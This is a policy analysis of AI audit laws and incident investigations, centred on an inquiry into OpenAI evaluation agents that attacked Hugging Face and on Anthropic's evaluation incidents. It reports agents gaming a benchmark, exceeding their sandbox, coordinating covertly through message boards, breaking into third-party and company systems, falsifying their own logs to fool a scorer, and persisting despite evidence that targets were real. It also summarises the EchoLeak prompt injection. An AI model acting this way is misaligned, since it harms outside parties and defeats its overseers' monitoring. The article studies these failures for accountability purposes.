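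Under the version of the Illinois Act that the Senate passed, checking whether a developer reported its incidents to the state appears to be an optional part of the audit. The Act limits the audit to "this Section", which covers frameworks and transparency reports, and the duty to report incidents is in a different section. LegiScan lists no later amendment, so this should be the final wording. The auditor would still check that the company has a procedure for spotting and handling incidents, since the framework must describe one. *Illinois Enacts AI Safety Law* (Levi, Ridgway and colleagues, 2026) describes the audit more broadly, as covering the developer's compliance with the Act's obligations.

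The developer picks and pays the auditor. Neither may have a financial interest in the other, and the payment can't depend on the findings. No equivalent of the EU's ten-year limit applies, so the same firm can audit the same developer indefinitely.

The Illinois Act gives the auditor access to "all materials reasonably necessary", including unredacted versions of whatever the developer has published under the Act. But the developer may restrict note-taking and copying and require the auditor to read everything on its premises. The word "materials" also may not cover experiments on the model. The EU regulation names testing environments, IT systems and personnel, whereas an auditor in Illinois who wanted to run experiments would have to argue that a model is a material, or that the Act's list is only a set of examples. The second argument is reasonable, since access under the Act is "not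 limited to" what it lists.

Within 30 days of receiving the audit report, the developer must publish a summary and a redacted copy. The developer may redact what it needs to in order to protect trade secrets, cybersecurity, public safety or national security, or to comply with other laws. It must describe what kind of information it removed and why, as far as it can without revealing that information. The state's emergency management agency and its Attorney General also receive the redacted copy, and if they request access to the report, that version is redacted too. Elsewhere the Act exempts unredacted audit reports "in the possession of" those two offices from freedom of information requests, so the drafters evidently expected the state to obtain one sometimes, though the text doesn't explain how.

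Late amendments to the Illinois bill addressed concerns from Senate Republicans, the group Secure AI, the emergency agency and Anthropic, according to Rewind 93.5's *Illinois lawmakers pass landmark AI accountability bill*. The amendments clarified who may audit, what the audit should include and how to protect proprietary information. Anthropic therefore had some influence on the terms of an audit that it will presumably undergo. That is ordinary in lawmaking, and a developer does know which kinds of access are practical, but it is relevant when reading the list of what auditors must cover.

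Lawmakers also moved the start from 2027 to 2028. Daniel Didech, the bill's House sponsor, was comfortable with the audit duty because he thought small specialist firms and the large accounting firms could already do the work. MultiState was less sure and described the delay as time for the field to build the expertise the law will need.

A developer may follow federal rules instead of the Illinois ones only if the federal rules also require independent audits that are at least substantially equivalent. The White House Accord, the agreement between AI companies and the Trump administration, is unlikely to qualify because it is voluntary.

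### California regulates the auditors

Two California laws from September 2026 regulate the people who perform AI audits but let companies decide whether to be audited.

From 1 January 2029, California's AB 1405 (CalMatters, *AB 1405*, 2026) bars anyone from selling or conducting a "covered AI audit" in California without registering with the state. An audit is covered if it assesses the controls, processes or systems that a company needs to comply with state law. An outside test of how often a chatbot gives dangerous chemistry advice would therefore need no registration, unless the tester was also checking legal compliance.

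AB 1405 is better than the Illinois Act in one important way: it requires the auditor's report to state the audit's scope, objectives and limitations, including anything within the scope that the auditor did not assess and any material gaps in evidence or access. Illinois requires the auditor to describe the methodology and the information reviewed, so readers must work out for themselves what is missing. But in California the report goes to the company that paid for it, and AB 1405 doesn't require anyone to publish it, so few people may read about the audit's limitations. The state's website will show the auditor's registration details and procedures.

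Licensed accountants can satisfy the reporting and independence rules by following their own professional standards, provided that their reports deal with the required subjects.

SB 813, the second law, creates a higher grade of auditor called an independent verification organisation. The state must develop the criteria by 2028, with advice from working groups that include AI safety experts and engineers from competing AI companies. GovBuddy's *SB 813* (2026) reprints the law, which states that it doesn't require any developer to hire such an organisation or undergo an audit. Each organisation will report to the legislature every year on its methods, governance and funding, but it doesn't have to report what it found at any company.

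According to a California State Assembly analysis, an earlier draft provided for a dedicated commission that would have published standards for meeting the legal minimum and "advanced" standards for systems that substantially exceed it. The advanced standards would have given auditors a benchmark besides the law and the company's own promises. The enacted text includes neither the commission nor the advanced standards.

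Companies may still have a reason to buy these audits. If someone sues over harm from an AI system, a court may consider that the defendant was audited to a recognised standard, although the audit doesn't decide the case. This also gives companies a reason to prefer audits that will look good in court. Justine Gluck of the Future of Privacy Forum told MLex (2026) that 2027 would be "the year of the AI audit". Compulsory audits start after that, in Illinois.

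### New York City's single ratio

New York City's Local Law 144 gives auditors a very narrow mandate. It bans the use of an automated tool to screen candidates for jobs or promotions unless an independent auditor has tested it for bias within the past year. The city has enforced the law since July 2023.

The auditor must calculate the selection rate, or the share of candidates the tool lets through, for each sex, each racial or ethnic group, and combinations of the two. The auditor then divides each rate by the highest rate among the groups. If a tool passes 40 of 100 men and 30 of 100 women, the women's "impact ratio" is 0.30 divided by 0.40, or 0.75. The employer posts a summary of the results on its website.

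Local Law 144 sets no minimum impact ratio. A tool with a ratio of 0.4 satisfies the law as long as the employer publishes the figure, although the employer might then face a discrimination claim under other laws. The calculation excludes age and disability, and it doesn't measure how well the tool picks employees.

A mandate this narrow should make audits cheap, comparable across employers and hard to manipulate, but most employers appeared to avoid it. For *Null Compliance* (Wright, Muenster and colleagues, 2024), student investigators checked 391 employers and found that 18 had posted audit reports and 13 had posted the notices that candidates should receive. The researchers could not tell how many of the others were breaking the law, because it applies only to tools that substantially assist or replace human judgement, and each employer decides for itself whether its tool does. An employer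 with no audit on its website might have no such tool, might have concluded that its tool didn't count, or might be ignoring the law.

Enforcement didn't clear this up. In December 2025 the New York State Comptroller published a review of how the city had enforced the law. The city's department had checked 32 companies and found one case of non-compliance. The Comptroller's auditors found at least 17 potential cases among the same companies.

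Local Law 144 defined exactly what the auditor must calculate but was vague about which employers need an auditor. The Illinois thresholds are clearer because they use revenue and computing power, which a company can't easily reinterpret.

| | EU (DSA, Article 37) | Illinois (SB 315) | California (AB 1405, SB 813) | New York City (Local Law 144) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Who undergoes an audit | Online services with 45 million or more monthly EU users, once designated | Developers above 10^26 operations and $500 million revenue | Anyone who chooses to | Employers that use automated hiring tools |
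| Against what | All due diligence duties and signed codes | The Act's section on frameworks and transparency, which includes following the developer's own framework | Controls needed to comply with state law | No pass mark, only bias ratios |
| How often | At least yearly | Yearly from 2028 | No set interval | Within the year before use |
| Who picks the auditor | The provider | The developer | The company, from a state register from 2029 | The employer, or the tool's vendor |
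| What the public sees | The report, without confidential parts | A summary and a redacted report | The auditor's registration details | A summary of the ratios |

In every column of the table, the company under audit or its supplier picks the auditor. Cooley's *Illinois SB 315 signals next phase of AI regulation* (2026) groups the Illinois audit with those under the DSA and South Carolina's law on designing online services for children, as part of a shift from documenting risk management to proving that it works. That is a fair description of the aim, but how much an audit proves depends on the entries in the table's second row.

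### After an incident, the company investigates

California, New York and Illinois all require developers to report "critical safety incidents". According to Levi and colleagues, the deadline is 72 hours in Illinois and New York and 15 days in California. Davis Wright Tremaine's *Illinois Enacts Frontier AI Safety Law* (2026) argues that the three laws are now so alike that they amount to a national standard in practice.

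The Illinois Act requires a developer's incident report to give only the date, the reasons the event qualifies, and "a short and plain statement" describing it. The report doesn't have to state the cause, and the developer may amend it after learning more but isn't required to. The emergency agency and the Attorney General must review each report, and from 2029 the agency will produce a yearly summary of anonymised, aggregated incidents for the legislature and the governor. The individual reports are exempt from freedom of information requests, and the summary will be of little help to readers who want to know why a particular system failed.

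The definition is close to the Californian one and also leaves out many events that people would want investigated. Losing control of a model, or letting someone steal or tamper with its weights (the numbers that make up the trained model), counts only if it causes death or injury. A model deceiving its developer to get around controls counts only if this shows materially increased catastrophic risk.

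The attack on Hugging Face in July 2026 would be a hard case. Nobody died, and no one has shown damage anywhere near $1 billion. That leaves deception as the remaining ground, but deception doesn't count if it happens in an evaluation designed to elicit it. OpenAI's agents were taking a cybersecurity evaluation at the time, so the exception could apply, though a test of hacking skill is arguably not designed to elicit deception. This question would probably not be settled within the 72 hours.

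Article 73 of the EU AI Act covers serious incidents involving "high-risk" systems, such as those used in hiring or critical infrastructure. The provider must report to the national authority, normally within 15 days, but within 10 after a death and two after a serious disruption of critical infrastructure. It must also investigate without delay, assess the risk and take corrective action. Before informing the authorities, it may not alter the system in a way that could affect a later evaluation of the causes. This rule resembles the practice of leaving wreckage in place for accident investigators, and none of the American provisions described here has an equivalent. If the agent in the deletion case from the first section counted as high-risk, the rule would stop the software firm from retraining or reconfiguring it before informing the authorities.

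Providers of the most powerful general-purpose models have a separate duty to track, document and report serious incidents. Under the EU's Code of Practice, which companies may sign to show that they comply, the report should include the chain of events and a root cause analysis covering the model's outputs, the inputs that led to them and any safeguards that failed. The final report is due within 60 days after the company resolves the incident. These requirements fill much of the gap that the Act leaves on reporting findings, but the company still does the analysis itself. It sends the report to the Commission's AI Office and has no duty to publish the full version.

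Article 92 of the AI Act lets the Commission evaluate a general-purpose model itself instead of relying on the company's account. It can do so when the documents it has requested are insufficient to judge compliance, or to investigate systemic risks, particularly after a warning from the Act's panel of independent scientists. It can appoint outside experts, demand access to the model, including its source code, and fine a provider that refuses. Of the powers described here, these are the closest to an accident investigator's, but the Commission also enforces the Act. A company that opens its records under Article 92 therefore opens them to the body that may fine it. The Commission would also have to judge its own supervision if that had contributed to the failure, a conflict that Congress made the NTSB independent to avoid.

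### What enforcers look for

Where there is no dedicated investigator, authorities that can already compel evidence do some of the work. In the United States, the Federal Trade Commission (FTC), which polices unfair and deceptive business practices, has opened an investigation into AI developers, and California sued OpenAI in November 2026.

An enforcer can order a company to produce documents and answer questions, and can ask a court to step in if the company refuses. Neither the CSRB nor METR could do that. A company under such an order also risks more if it searches its files carelessly. When Boeing failed to find its 1980 fuel tank study, it faced some embarrassment and a letter from the GAO. A company that holds back a document in litigation can face penalties from the judge, and its opponents can question the people who did the search. The enforcer also doesn't depend on the company's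 goodwill for its next contract, as the reviewer of the deleted client records did.

But as in the deletion case, the enforcer is looking for a broken rule. The Illinois Act, for example, forbids a developer to make a materially false or misleading statement about catastrophic risk, unless the statement was made in good faith and was reasonable in the circumstances. A case under that provision would depend on what the company's managers knew when they published the statement. The enforcer's lawyers would have little reason to find out why the monitoring system missed the agents, unless the answer helped to show what the managers knew.

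A company may also settle a case by paying and agreeing to change its conduct without admitting anything, and the evidence can then stay confidential. An NTSB investigation, by contrast, ends in a public report even if the airline doesn't want one. Only the Attorney General can enforce the Illinois Act, so if the state decides not to sue, a customer who suffered a loss can't use the Act to make the facts public.

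Parliamentary committees usually investigate to decide what law to pass. A committee, such as those that have heard AI companies in Australia, can question executives in public on subjects that no statute covers yet, and may ask better questions than other investigators do. But it rarely has technical staff to check the answers. Letters from individual American senators and representatives, like those that followed the Hugging Face inquiry, have less force than a hearing because the recipient can ignore them.

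## What was left out of the independent investigation of the OpenAI and Hugging Face attack?

No law required OpenAI to let in outside investigators after its agents broke into Hugging Face in July 2026. It let in three, from the non-profits METR and Redwood Research, on terms it negotiated with them. Their report of 26 August describes those terms, including what they had agreed not to examine. OpenAI published its own account the same day, so readers can compare the two and see what the agreement left out.

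### The attack

Hugging Face is an online platform where AI developers share models and datasets. The agents that attacked it were taking an OpenAI test called ExploitGym, which measures how well a model can break into software. In each task, the agent must exploit one specified flaw in a target program. On 7 July OpenAI began launching tens of thousands of agents on these tasks, in an environment it had designed to keep them off the internet. It had also switched off some safeguards so that the results would reflect everything the models could do.

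Many of the tasks were impossible. The benchmark's makers estimate that the specified flaw cannot be used to attack 30% to 40% of the target programs. Agents given impossible tasks looked for ways to cheat, and some discovered they could leave messages for one another. Between 8 and 13 July, about 1,200 agents exchanged more than 70,000 messages and files, and about 700 of them joined an attack on Hugging Face. According to OpenAI's technical report, which covers the whole episode, these agents ran code on 41 of the production workers that process Hugging Face's datasets and downloaded four of its private code repositories.

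Hugging Face locked the agents out on 13 July and announced on 16 July that an AI agent had attacked it, without knowing whose. The next day OpenAI, as a customer, asked Hugging Face whether the intruder had reached any of OpenAI's data. An internal alert on 19 July led OpenAI's staff to their own agents, and on 20 July they connected the two cases. OpenAI disclosed the connection on 21 July. On 24 July, as AI executives called for more detail, Fortune (2026) reported that OpenAI had promised a thorough review with external advisers, overseen by its Safety and Security Committee.

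### What the two sides agreed

On 29 July, the day after METR published its proposal for investigating such incidents, OpenAI reached an agreement with METR and Redwood. Hjalmar Wijk and Ajeya Cotra of METR and Ryan Greenblatt, Redwood's chief scientist, started work in OpenAI's offices that evening.

OpenAI limited the investigation to the period from 26 June to 13 July. It told the investigators it chose these dates because a model first gained administrator access to an internal OpenAI service on 26 June and the last meaningful attack on Hugging Face happened on 13 July. METR found support for the end date in the transcripts, but checking the start date was outside its remit. Almost all the evidence came from 7 July or later. OpenAI had replaced the internal service on 6 July, which it said erased the agents' earlier messages, and the investigators saw only one transcript from before then.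 News reports often say the investigation covered a single week, which fairly describes the evidence but not the agreed period.

The investigators had seven questions to answer. Six resemble questions from METR's own proposal. These six covered which models took part and whether OpenAI had meant to release them, what instructions the agents had, what they did and in what order, how they reasoned, whether they concealed their actions, and whether they worked together. OpenAI asked for the seventh, whether ExploitGym itself had contributed to the behaviour.

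The seventh question was whether the test had encouraged the agents' behaviour. The impossible tasks pushed agents towards cheating, and they could cheat on a large scale because OpenAI had launched so many at once, some with enough budget to run for days. *OpenAI, independent firms publish reports on rogue AI attack on Hugging Face* (Forlini, 2026) reports OpenAI's finding that 93% of the tasks agents discussed on their message board came from the hardest 22%. The agreement did not let the investigators ask whether training had also encouraged the behaviour, and none of the seven questions concerned OpenAI's staff, such as who noticed the warning signs and what they decided.

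The investigators were originally due to spend two days in OpenAI's offices, but two further invitations extended this to six. They could study the agents' logs only on the premises, according to a New York Times story that The Indian Express reprinted. They ended up with about 1,300 transcripts, including the agents' chains of thought, and 1.2 million entries from the message board. They also interviewed nine OpenAI researchers in some depth. They could not search OpenAI's systems themselves and had to ask for each dataset.

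The transcripts were too long for three people to read in six days, so the investigators had GPT-5.6 Sol read them, using about $400,000 of free credits from OpenAI. METR took no payment, and its policy allows credits of this kind. The credits can hardly be called a fee, since the investigators spent them on analysing OpenAI's own data.

OpenAI could remove any non-public information from the report, apart from a general description of the scope and terms. When it did, OpenAI and the investigators looked for wording that would mark the gap. OpenAI limited the report to thirty verbatim passages from the agents' reasoning. The investigators' private version had more than a hundred, so they paraphrased others in the report. OpenAI also removed some details of how it had trained and used the main model. It commented on structure, emphasis and tone, and the investigators made changes in response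 but stood by their conclusions.

The report opens with a statement that, except where noted, OpenAI redacted nothing important to the investigators' conclusions. Redacted reports seldom come with such an assurance, but it covers only the conclusions, which answer seven questions, none of them about training. A redacted passage about training could therefore matter a great deal to the public without being important to the conclusions.

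### What the agreement excluded

According to Redwood Research's summary of the investigators' report, the agreed subject was the agents' behaviour, reasoning and collaboration in the Hugging Face attack. Every other question was out of scope. OpenAI's own report is shorter, at 38 pages to the investigators' 91, but it covers more, starting in May and ending with the company's repair plans. The table compares the two reports to show what the investigation left out.

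| Date (2026) | What happened, by OpenAI's account | Place in the outside investigation |
|---|---|---|
| 8 to 26 May | Agents in training runs leave notes for each other, and some reach the internet | Out of scope |
| 26 June to 4 July | Agents take administrator control of an internal service, which then crashes | In scope, but with only one transcript |
| 27 June | Responders trace an alert to the agents and let the test continue | Date in scope, decision out of scope |
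| 7 to 13 July | Agents attack Hugging Face | In scope, with about 1,300 transcripts |
| 19 July | Agents take over parts of OpenAI's own infrastructure | Out of scope |
| From 20 July | OpenAI contains the agents and plans repairs | Out of scope |

The message board began on 12 May, when an agent in a training run could not reach a protein file it needed and left a note asking any other agent that had the file to upload it. The next day, other agents began finding such notes and writing their own. By 26 May agents had used information from the board to reach the internet, and an internal team at OpenAI had seen some of this. OpenAI had therefore seen an early version of the July behaviour about six weeks before the attack, but the investigators could not ask what anyone had done about it.

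An accident investigator would probably object most to the omission of the 27 June alert. A monitoring tool flagged unusual network activity, and responders traced it to an ExploitGym run in which agents were using the internal service as a message board. The on-call staff advised that there was no need to stop the run. A week later the agents' traffic crashed the service, and OpenAI took it offline, made repairs over two days and resumed the tests on 7 July. OpenAI says the leaders responsible for detecting and responding to incidents did not appreciate the message board's significance at that time.

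All of this happened inside the agreed period, but the investigators could not examine it because none of their questions covered it. Nobody outside OpenAI has published findings on what the on-call staff knew, what they were instructed to do, or whether anyone with authority to stop the run heard about it. OpenAI concedes that, with hindsight, some early signals could have led to an earlier response, and says it is separately reviewing how it handles such incidents.

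The investigation also excluded 19 July, when agents gained administrator control over part of OpenAI's cloud infrastructure and may have exposed some of it to internet traffic. Some of those agents ran on another unreleased model, from the same family as GPT-6 Astra, the flagship that OpenAI began releasing in September. If two differently trained models both behaved this way, the cause is less likely to be a quirk of one of them. The investigators had no transcripts from that day and could not compare the two.

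The investigators also found leads they weren't allowed to follow. One OpenAI researcher told them that the company had trained agents to collaborate in certain cases, which might explain why so many agents took orders from others on the board. OpenAI's report supports this idea, since it says the main model was trained for persistence and for working with other agents. Other researchers said that the models had been setting up improvised message boards since at least May. But the agreement excluded the training and any wider pattern of such behavior. It also excluded whether the agents would have done something worse under other conditions, whether they had used the board to attack anyone besides Hugging Face, and whether OpenAI's usual safeguards would have stopped them.

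### A model that nobody could run

METR could not query the unreleased OpenAI research model that about 95% of the agents in the attack ran on. The rest ran on GPT-5.6 Sol. OpenAI stopped all use of the research model on 25 July, four days before the agreement, then encrypted it and moved it to restricted storage. OpenAI said that its own researchers couldn't query it either.

The investigators could read what the model had done but could not test why, because OpenAI had cut off access to it. OpenAI had a good reason, since the model had just helped to break into another company. With access, the investigators might have given it solvable versions of the same tasks, to see whether it still looked for other agents and joined their projects. Or they might have told it plainly that nobody would check how it got its answers. If the attacks stopped in one version and continued in another, that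 would be much better evidence of a cause than the reasons an agent wrote down at the time.

These experiments are still possible because OpenAI has kept the model. They would require a secure place to run it, more than six days, and an agreement that covers questions about causes.

### How the findings changed with each visit

On their first visit, the investigators started with about 80 transcripts that OpenAI had selected and a partial copy of the message board. They asked for more and got about 200 more transcripts. They received the full message board late on the last day. In the draft they sent to OpenAI on 1 August, they wrote that they could not draw confident conclusions.

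Two days later, the investigators proposed a much broader set of data, but said they would continue with what they had, to move faster, as long as they could describe its limits. OpenAI chose the second option, saying that collecting everything would take substantially longer. The evidence was therefore narrow at that stage partly by the investigators' own choice, which some of the later criticism overlooks.

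During the second visit, on 5 and 6 August, the investigators worked out the approximate time of each action and began tracing messages to the agents that had written them, which let them measure how much they were missing. In a random sample of 100 messages, 15 concerned the Hugging Face attack, and the investigators could find the author of only three of those in their transcripts. OpenAI repeated the test on a larger sample and estimated that the transcripts held roughly 30% of the activity. OpenAI had selected the transcripts by searching for signs of the intrusion, so they probably underrepresented agents that had mainly organised or advised.

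In response to this result, OpenAI invited the investigators back for 15 and 16 August and gave them about 1,200 transcripts, some of which they already had. A simple search had selected the transcripts of any agent that had used the main board. This time the investigators found the exact action behind 93 of 100 sampled messages and a likely author for six more. They concluded they had a little over 90% of the relevant activity.

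Once most of the gaps were filled, the investigators found that several earlier ideas were wrong. "PHASEONE", a recurring word in the messages, was the name of an agent that was one of the main organisers. They had thought it was a stage in one of the agents' joint projects. They also learned that agents had falsified parts of the record they were reading. At least 96 transcripts, about 7% of the total, showed an agent running one command when it had run another. All the cases they found were small and obvious tests, and an earlier search for deception had missed them.

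Cotra told the New York Times that the investigators learned about the complex way the agents had organised themselves only on their last day on site. If OpenAI had held to the original two days, the public might have received a report with about a third of the evidence and no mention of the falsified records. The report would presumably have included a warning about incomplete data, but readers would not have known what was missing.

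More time would also have reduced the investigators' dependence on GPT-5.6 Sol, which produced well over a thousand pages of analysis. Sol once left a large amount of data out of a draft chart, and it invented differences between two sets of transcripts. Wijk said it was often swayed by the reasoning of the agents it was reading about. In one case, an agent had given a malicious code change a harmless description, and Sol's write-up did not make clear that this was deceptive. Sol was also one of the two models in the attack. The investigators saw no sign that it was lying to them, but they weren't confident they would have noticed. They also didn't have time to read much of the output from several of the twelve searches they ran across the full set of transcripts, including the one on how the agents had organised their teams.

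### What the investigation established

The investigators explained the agents' motive more fully than OpenAI's report did. The agents attacked Hugging Face mainly to learn how an automated scorer worked, because they wrongly believed it would read their transcripts and fail them for getting the answers in the wrong way. OpenAI was not running that check. The agents had worked out how to generate the answers within hours of finding one another, and could have submitted them on the first evening and passed. Schneier on Security's *More on the OpenAI Agent's Attack on Hugging Face* (2026) quotes Hugging Face's timeline, in which the company inferred that the agent was after the benchmark's solutions.

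The agents' motive matters for prevention. A company that thinks its agents set out to steal answers will hide the answers better, but agents that already have them may attack someone anyway. Nobody could have corrected the account of the motive without the agents' messages and reasoning, so the investigators' access to those produced a finding that neither company had published.

The investigators also found that the agents often recognised that the attack was outside their task and joined in anyway. Their searches turned up only three to six cases in which an agent considered alerting a human, and none in which it did so. When agents tampered with records, they usually wrote that they were trying to fool the scorer, and only rarely that they wanted to hide something from people. This last finding is the least certain, because the investigators relied on Sol to look for it.

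### The complaints and the replies

Buck Shlegeris, the chief executive of Redwood, told the New York Times that the investigation had covered a small part of what happened and "arguably not even the most important parts". He thought the takeover of OpenAI's infrastructure mattered more for judging how severe the incident was and whether OpenAI was fixing it. He had no obvious reason to belittle the report, since his chief scientist had helped write it.

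People who discussed the report online made similar points about the short period and the missing model. Some also argued that a report isn't independent if the company can remove passages from it, pays for the computing and decides whether the investigators will ever come back. One called for the kind of access that the NTSB has. These critics are right that the investigators depended on the company, but they are a little harsh on the report, since the investigators published an unflattering account and disclosed most of the restrictions themselves. The investigators also wrote in a footnote that they did not want to discourage companies from inviting outsiders in, and that this had affected judgement calls during drafting and redaction.

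OpenAI's main reply is that it brought the investigators in while its own inquiry was still running, invited them back twice and supported publication. A spokesperson told the New York Times that the company would use what it had learned to improve its support for future independent investigations. METR thanked OpenAI for being forthcoming and called the exercise an excellent precedent. It probably is a precedent for letting outsiders in at all, but it is less clear whether later investigators will have to accept the same terms. When OpenAI announced agreements with four outside assessors in November, Mother Jones' *OpenAI's "independent assessment" doesn't look independent at all* (2026) pointed to restrictions on access in those too.

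OpenAI's own report covers the two months that critics wanted the independent investigators to examine. This addresses the complaint that the public heard nothing about May or 19 July, but OpenAI's account of those events is not independent. The investigators had not seen the report before publication and had no remit to confirm it. OpenAI says that CrowdStrike, a security company, helped validate key findings, but OpenAI had hired CrowdStrike to assist its lawyers. As Forlini noted, OpenAI also left out the exact prompt it gave the agents.

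On 31 July, House Homeland Security Committee Democrats (2026) requested a briefing about the attack and OpenAI's apparent failure to detect it in real time. On 10 August, Representative Greg Casar led dozens of members in asking for the logs, and OpenAI answered on 31 August by pointing to the published reports. Casar (2026) replied that six days of supervised access for "hand-picked investigators" was not public release, and that he was deeply concerned about the investigation's limited scope. His remaining questions included how often OpenAI's models had reached the internet without permission, how OpenAI had rated the models under its own safety framework, and whether it had told any government agency about the incident. The agreement with METR and Redwood covered none of those questions.

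After the July alert, OpenAI paused a number of evaluations and took the compromised service offline before resuming them. Casar was therefore inaccurate when he wrote in his letter that OpenAI had let evaluations continue after both the June and the July alerts.

Senator Richard Blumenthal wrote on 9 September about activity that the investigators had not been asked to look for. According to Sen. Blumenthal's office (2026), researchers had found nearly 20,000 posts on an abandoned German website by agents that identified themselves as OpenAI's and had used the site for weeks. The researchers suggested that OpenAI had known by June. Blumenthal asked whether METR and Redwood had received data about the site, and whether OpenAI had denied them anything they requested. The investigators' timeline partly answers the second question. It shows that OpenAI turned down their broadest request, citing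 time, and later supplied most of a revised one.

Senator Josh Hawley, who chairs a Senate subcommittee on disaster management, opened an investigation in the same week. He wrote that OpenAI knew its agents were misbehaving and "let the evaluations continue anyway", according to MeriTalk. The outside investigators could not have settled this, because what OpenAI knew was not in their scope. OpenAI's report partly supports his claim, since responders knew about the message board on 27 June. Whether that means the company knew depends on how far up the news went, and OpenAI's statement about its leaders suggests it did not go far.

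Hawley also complained that the auditors could not query the main model and that OpenAI had "redacted many important details" about it. The report's opening statement doesn't really contradict him, because it makes an exception for redactions marked in the text, including OpenAI's removal of details about the model's training and use. The usual justification is that such details are trade secrets. Heidy Khlaaf, chief scientist of the AI Now Institute, told the New York Times that nuclear and aviation companies also care about their intellectual property but still give access to their systems.

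Hawley asked for internal communications, logs, source code and the agreements with the outside auditors by 1 October. The agreements would show whether the investigators had asked to cover a longer period or more questions and been refused, which is unclear from their report.

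## How far back should an AI incident investigation trace the causes?

Every cause has a cause, so an investigation has no natural end. In the deletion case from the first section, the agent deleted the backups because it had permission to, and it had permission because the firm wanted to save on storage. An investigator could then ask why the firm was short of money, and why its customers paid so little. The stopping rule is whatever determines where the search ends.

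Investigators in older fields have lists of where to look for causes. *Incident Analysis for AI Agents* describes one from aviation, the Human Factors Analysis and Classification System, which sorts causes into four levels. From lowest to highest, these are the unsafe act itself, such as a pilot's slip, the conditions that made it likely, supervision, and the organisation as a whole. Someone still has to decide how many levels to examine. In the Hugging Face inquiry, the agreement with OpenAI set that limit by excluding training and staff decisions.

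Most investigators want to reach a root cause, meaning an underlying condition without which the event, or events like it, would probably not have happened. Suppose someone leaves a test network connected to the internet, and an AI agent attacks a stranger through it. Closing the connection would have prevented that attack, but the same agent may attack someone else once it has internet access for a legitimate reason. Under this definition, the open connection is a root cause of the first attack, and whatever made the agent ready to attack is a root cause of events like it.

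### METR's questions and the access they need

METR published its proposal, *How independent researchers could investigate AI propensities after misalignment incidents*, on 28 July 2026. A propensity is what a model tends to do, rather than what it can do. In May, METR's Frontier Risk Report documented 44 incidents in which agents deliberately acted against their users' intentions, too many to examine in depth. According to The Decoder, METR wants companies to log such incidents systematically and have independent researchers investigate the most serious ones, or at least thoroughly review the company's own investigation.

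Most questions about the models' behaviour, such as which models took part and whether they deceived people or colluded, had close counterparts in the Hugging Face agreement. METR would also ask which safeguards were active and whether the agent would have done something worse in other circumstances. Complete transcripts and interviews with staff would answer most of these questions. Investigators would have to run the models themselves in similar situations to learn what the agent would have done in other circumstances, because transcripts cover only what happened. METR could not do this at OpenAI.

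The remaining questions concern where the behaviour came from: whether particular training runs rewarded it, whether it appeared suddenly, and whether the developer's planned repairs would deal with the cause. To answer them, METR wants to search the training data with a language model given written instructions on what to look for, for example to count how often similar incidents happened during training. A more thorough investigation would also include ablation tests, in which researchers remove part of the training data, train again, and see whether the behaviour persists. Retraining a large model is expensive, which is presumably why METR calls these tests helpful but doesn't treat them as a basic requirement.

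An investigator can stop tracing causes once the evidence shows whether the proposed repair would work. For example, if a company plans to block one website after an incident, the investigator needs to know whether the agent would have used another.

A quick first report, which METR would accept, helps people who need to know whether an agent attacked them, but it can get the cause wrong, as Anthropic found that summer.

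### Old records limit later questions

*Incident Analysis for AI Agents* divides causes more finely than METR does. Besides training data, its system factors include human feedback, the learning methods, the developer's standing instructions to the model, and the scaffolding, which is the code that connects the model to its tools. Its contextual factors include how someone defined the task. The third class, cognitive errors, is closest to the event. The agent may overlook something, misunderstand it, choose badly, or carry out a good choice badly. The paper uses "cognitive" to label visible failures, without claiming that an agent thinks like a person.

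Their example is EchoLeak, a weakness in Microsoft 365 Copilot, an office assistant. An attacker could send an email containing hidden instructions that made Copilot leak confidential data. From public information, the researchers could name a possible cause in each class, but they could not answer the most important question, whether Copilot had mistaken the hidden instructions for the user's or had recognised that they were not and complied anyway. The two failures would need different fixes. To find out which occurred, they would need the email, the intermediate prompts and the model's reasoning.

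The three classes leave out the top two levels of the aviation system. An investigator could follow this scheme carefully, find a flaw in the training, and never ask who approved it. The records that Sidhu and colleagues recommend keeping would help, because they include registers of assumed risks, documented safeguards, and the routes by which staff approve a change or escalate a concern.

For technical causes, *Incident Analysis for AI Agents* recommends that developers keep complete inputs and outputs for every component, a log of changes for each model version, and the state of each tool before, during and after the agent used it. Public incident reports would contain redacted versions of these records, and investigators could ask for the rest.

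How long developers keep their records limits what investigators can find. In 2025, Anthropic stored customers' inputs and outputs for 30 days by default, and for up to two years if it detected a breach of its usage policies. Both Anthropic and OpenAI offered some customers the option of having nothing stored. There are good reasons for keeping logs only briefly or not at all, since they contain a lot of private information. But the people who set these retention periods probably weren't thinking about future investigations.

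The paper suggests keeping logs longer where an incident is more likely or would do more harm, for example when an agent can spend a user's money. That seems a fair compromise, but it depends on the developer correctly predicting which settings are dangerous. Anthropic would probably have been wrong about its own tests with outside partners, which it monitored less than it later wished. It had kept the transcripts, though, so in August 2026 it could still find an attack from January.

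### Anthropic's first and second explanations

OpenAI's disclosure in July prompted Anthropic, which develops the Claude models, to check its own cybersecurity tests. Anthropic reviewed 141,006 test runs, and on 30 July it reported three incidents. According to its *Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations* (2026), all three happened in capture-the-flag exercises, in which a model must break into a machine and find hidden information. An outside company, Irregular, had built the exercises. Anthropic told the models in the prompt that they had no internet access, but a misconfiguration had left the connection open.

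Claude Opus 4.7 attacked a real company whose name resembled that of the fictional target, and downloaded its users' data. An internal research model lost contact with its target, searched for it, and broke into an unrelated company's system. Claude Mythos 5 published malicious software on a public website. Anthropic judged these incidents "closer to a harness and operational failure than a model alignment failure" (the harness is the software that runs the test), but added that Mythos 5's persistence fell short of ideal behaviour.

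In September, Anthropic published a much longer assessment. It still thought that none of the incidents would have happened in a properly sealed environment, but it now also blamed the models for recklessness and biased reasoning, by which it meant reading the evidence in whatever way justified carrying on. It also regretted having made strong claims about what the models believed based on what they had written.

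The experiments on Mythos 5 explain the change. Anthropic showed fresh copies of the model each piece of evidence from the incident, one at a time and without the surrounding story. The copies judged that 79% of it came from real systems. During the incident, the model had clearly acknowledged such evidence in only about 1% of its actions. Anthropic then resampled the incident by editing the transcript at a chosen point and letting the model continue from there. When, just before the model committed to its plan, Anthropic added signs that the internet was real, the share of runs in which the model acknowledged this rose from about 11% to 88%, but the model went on attacking about as often as before. It gave up the original plan only when a message stated outright that the host was live on the public internet, and even then it searched for a simulated place to upload the software in 22% of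 runs.

The September assessment also added a fourth incident, from transcripts that Anthropic's first search had missed and staff found while collecting material for METR. In January, an early version of Claude Opus 4.6 had accidentally made its own target unreachable and tried to abandon the task, but the command failed because of a fault in Anthropic's harness. The model tried to give up seven more times during the run, and also broke into a third party's machine and read someone's personal information. After discovering the incident, Anthropic scanned about 481 million transcripts and found nothing else as serious.

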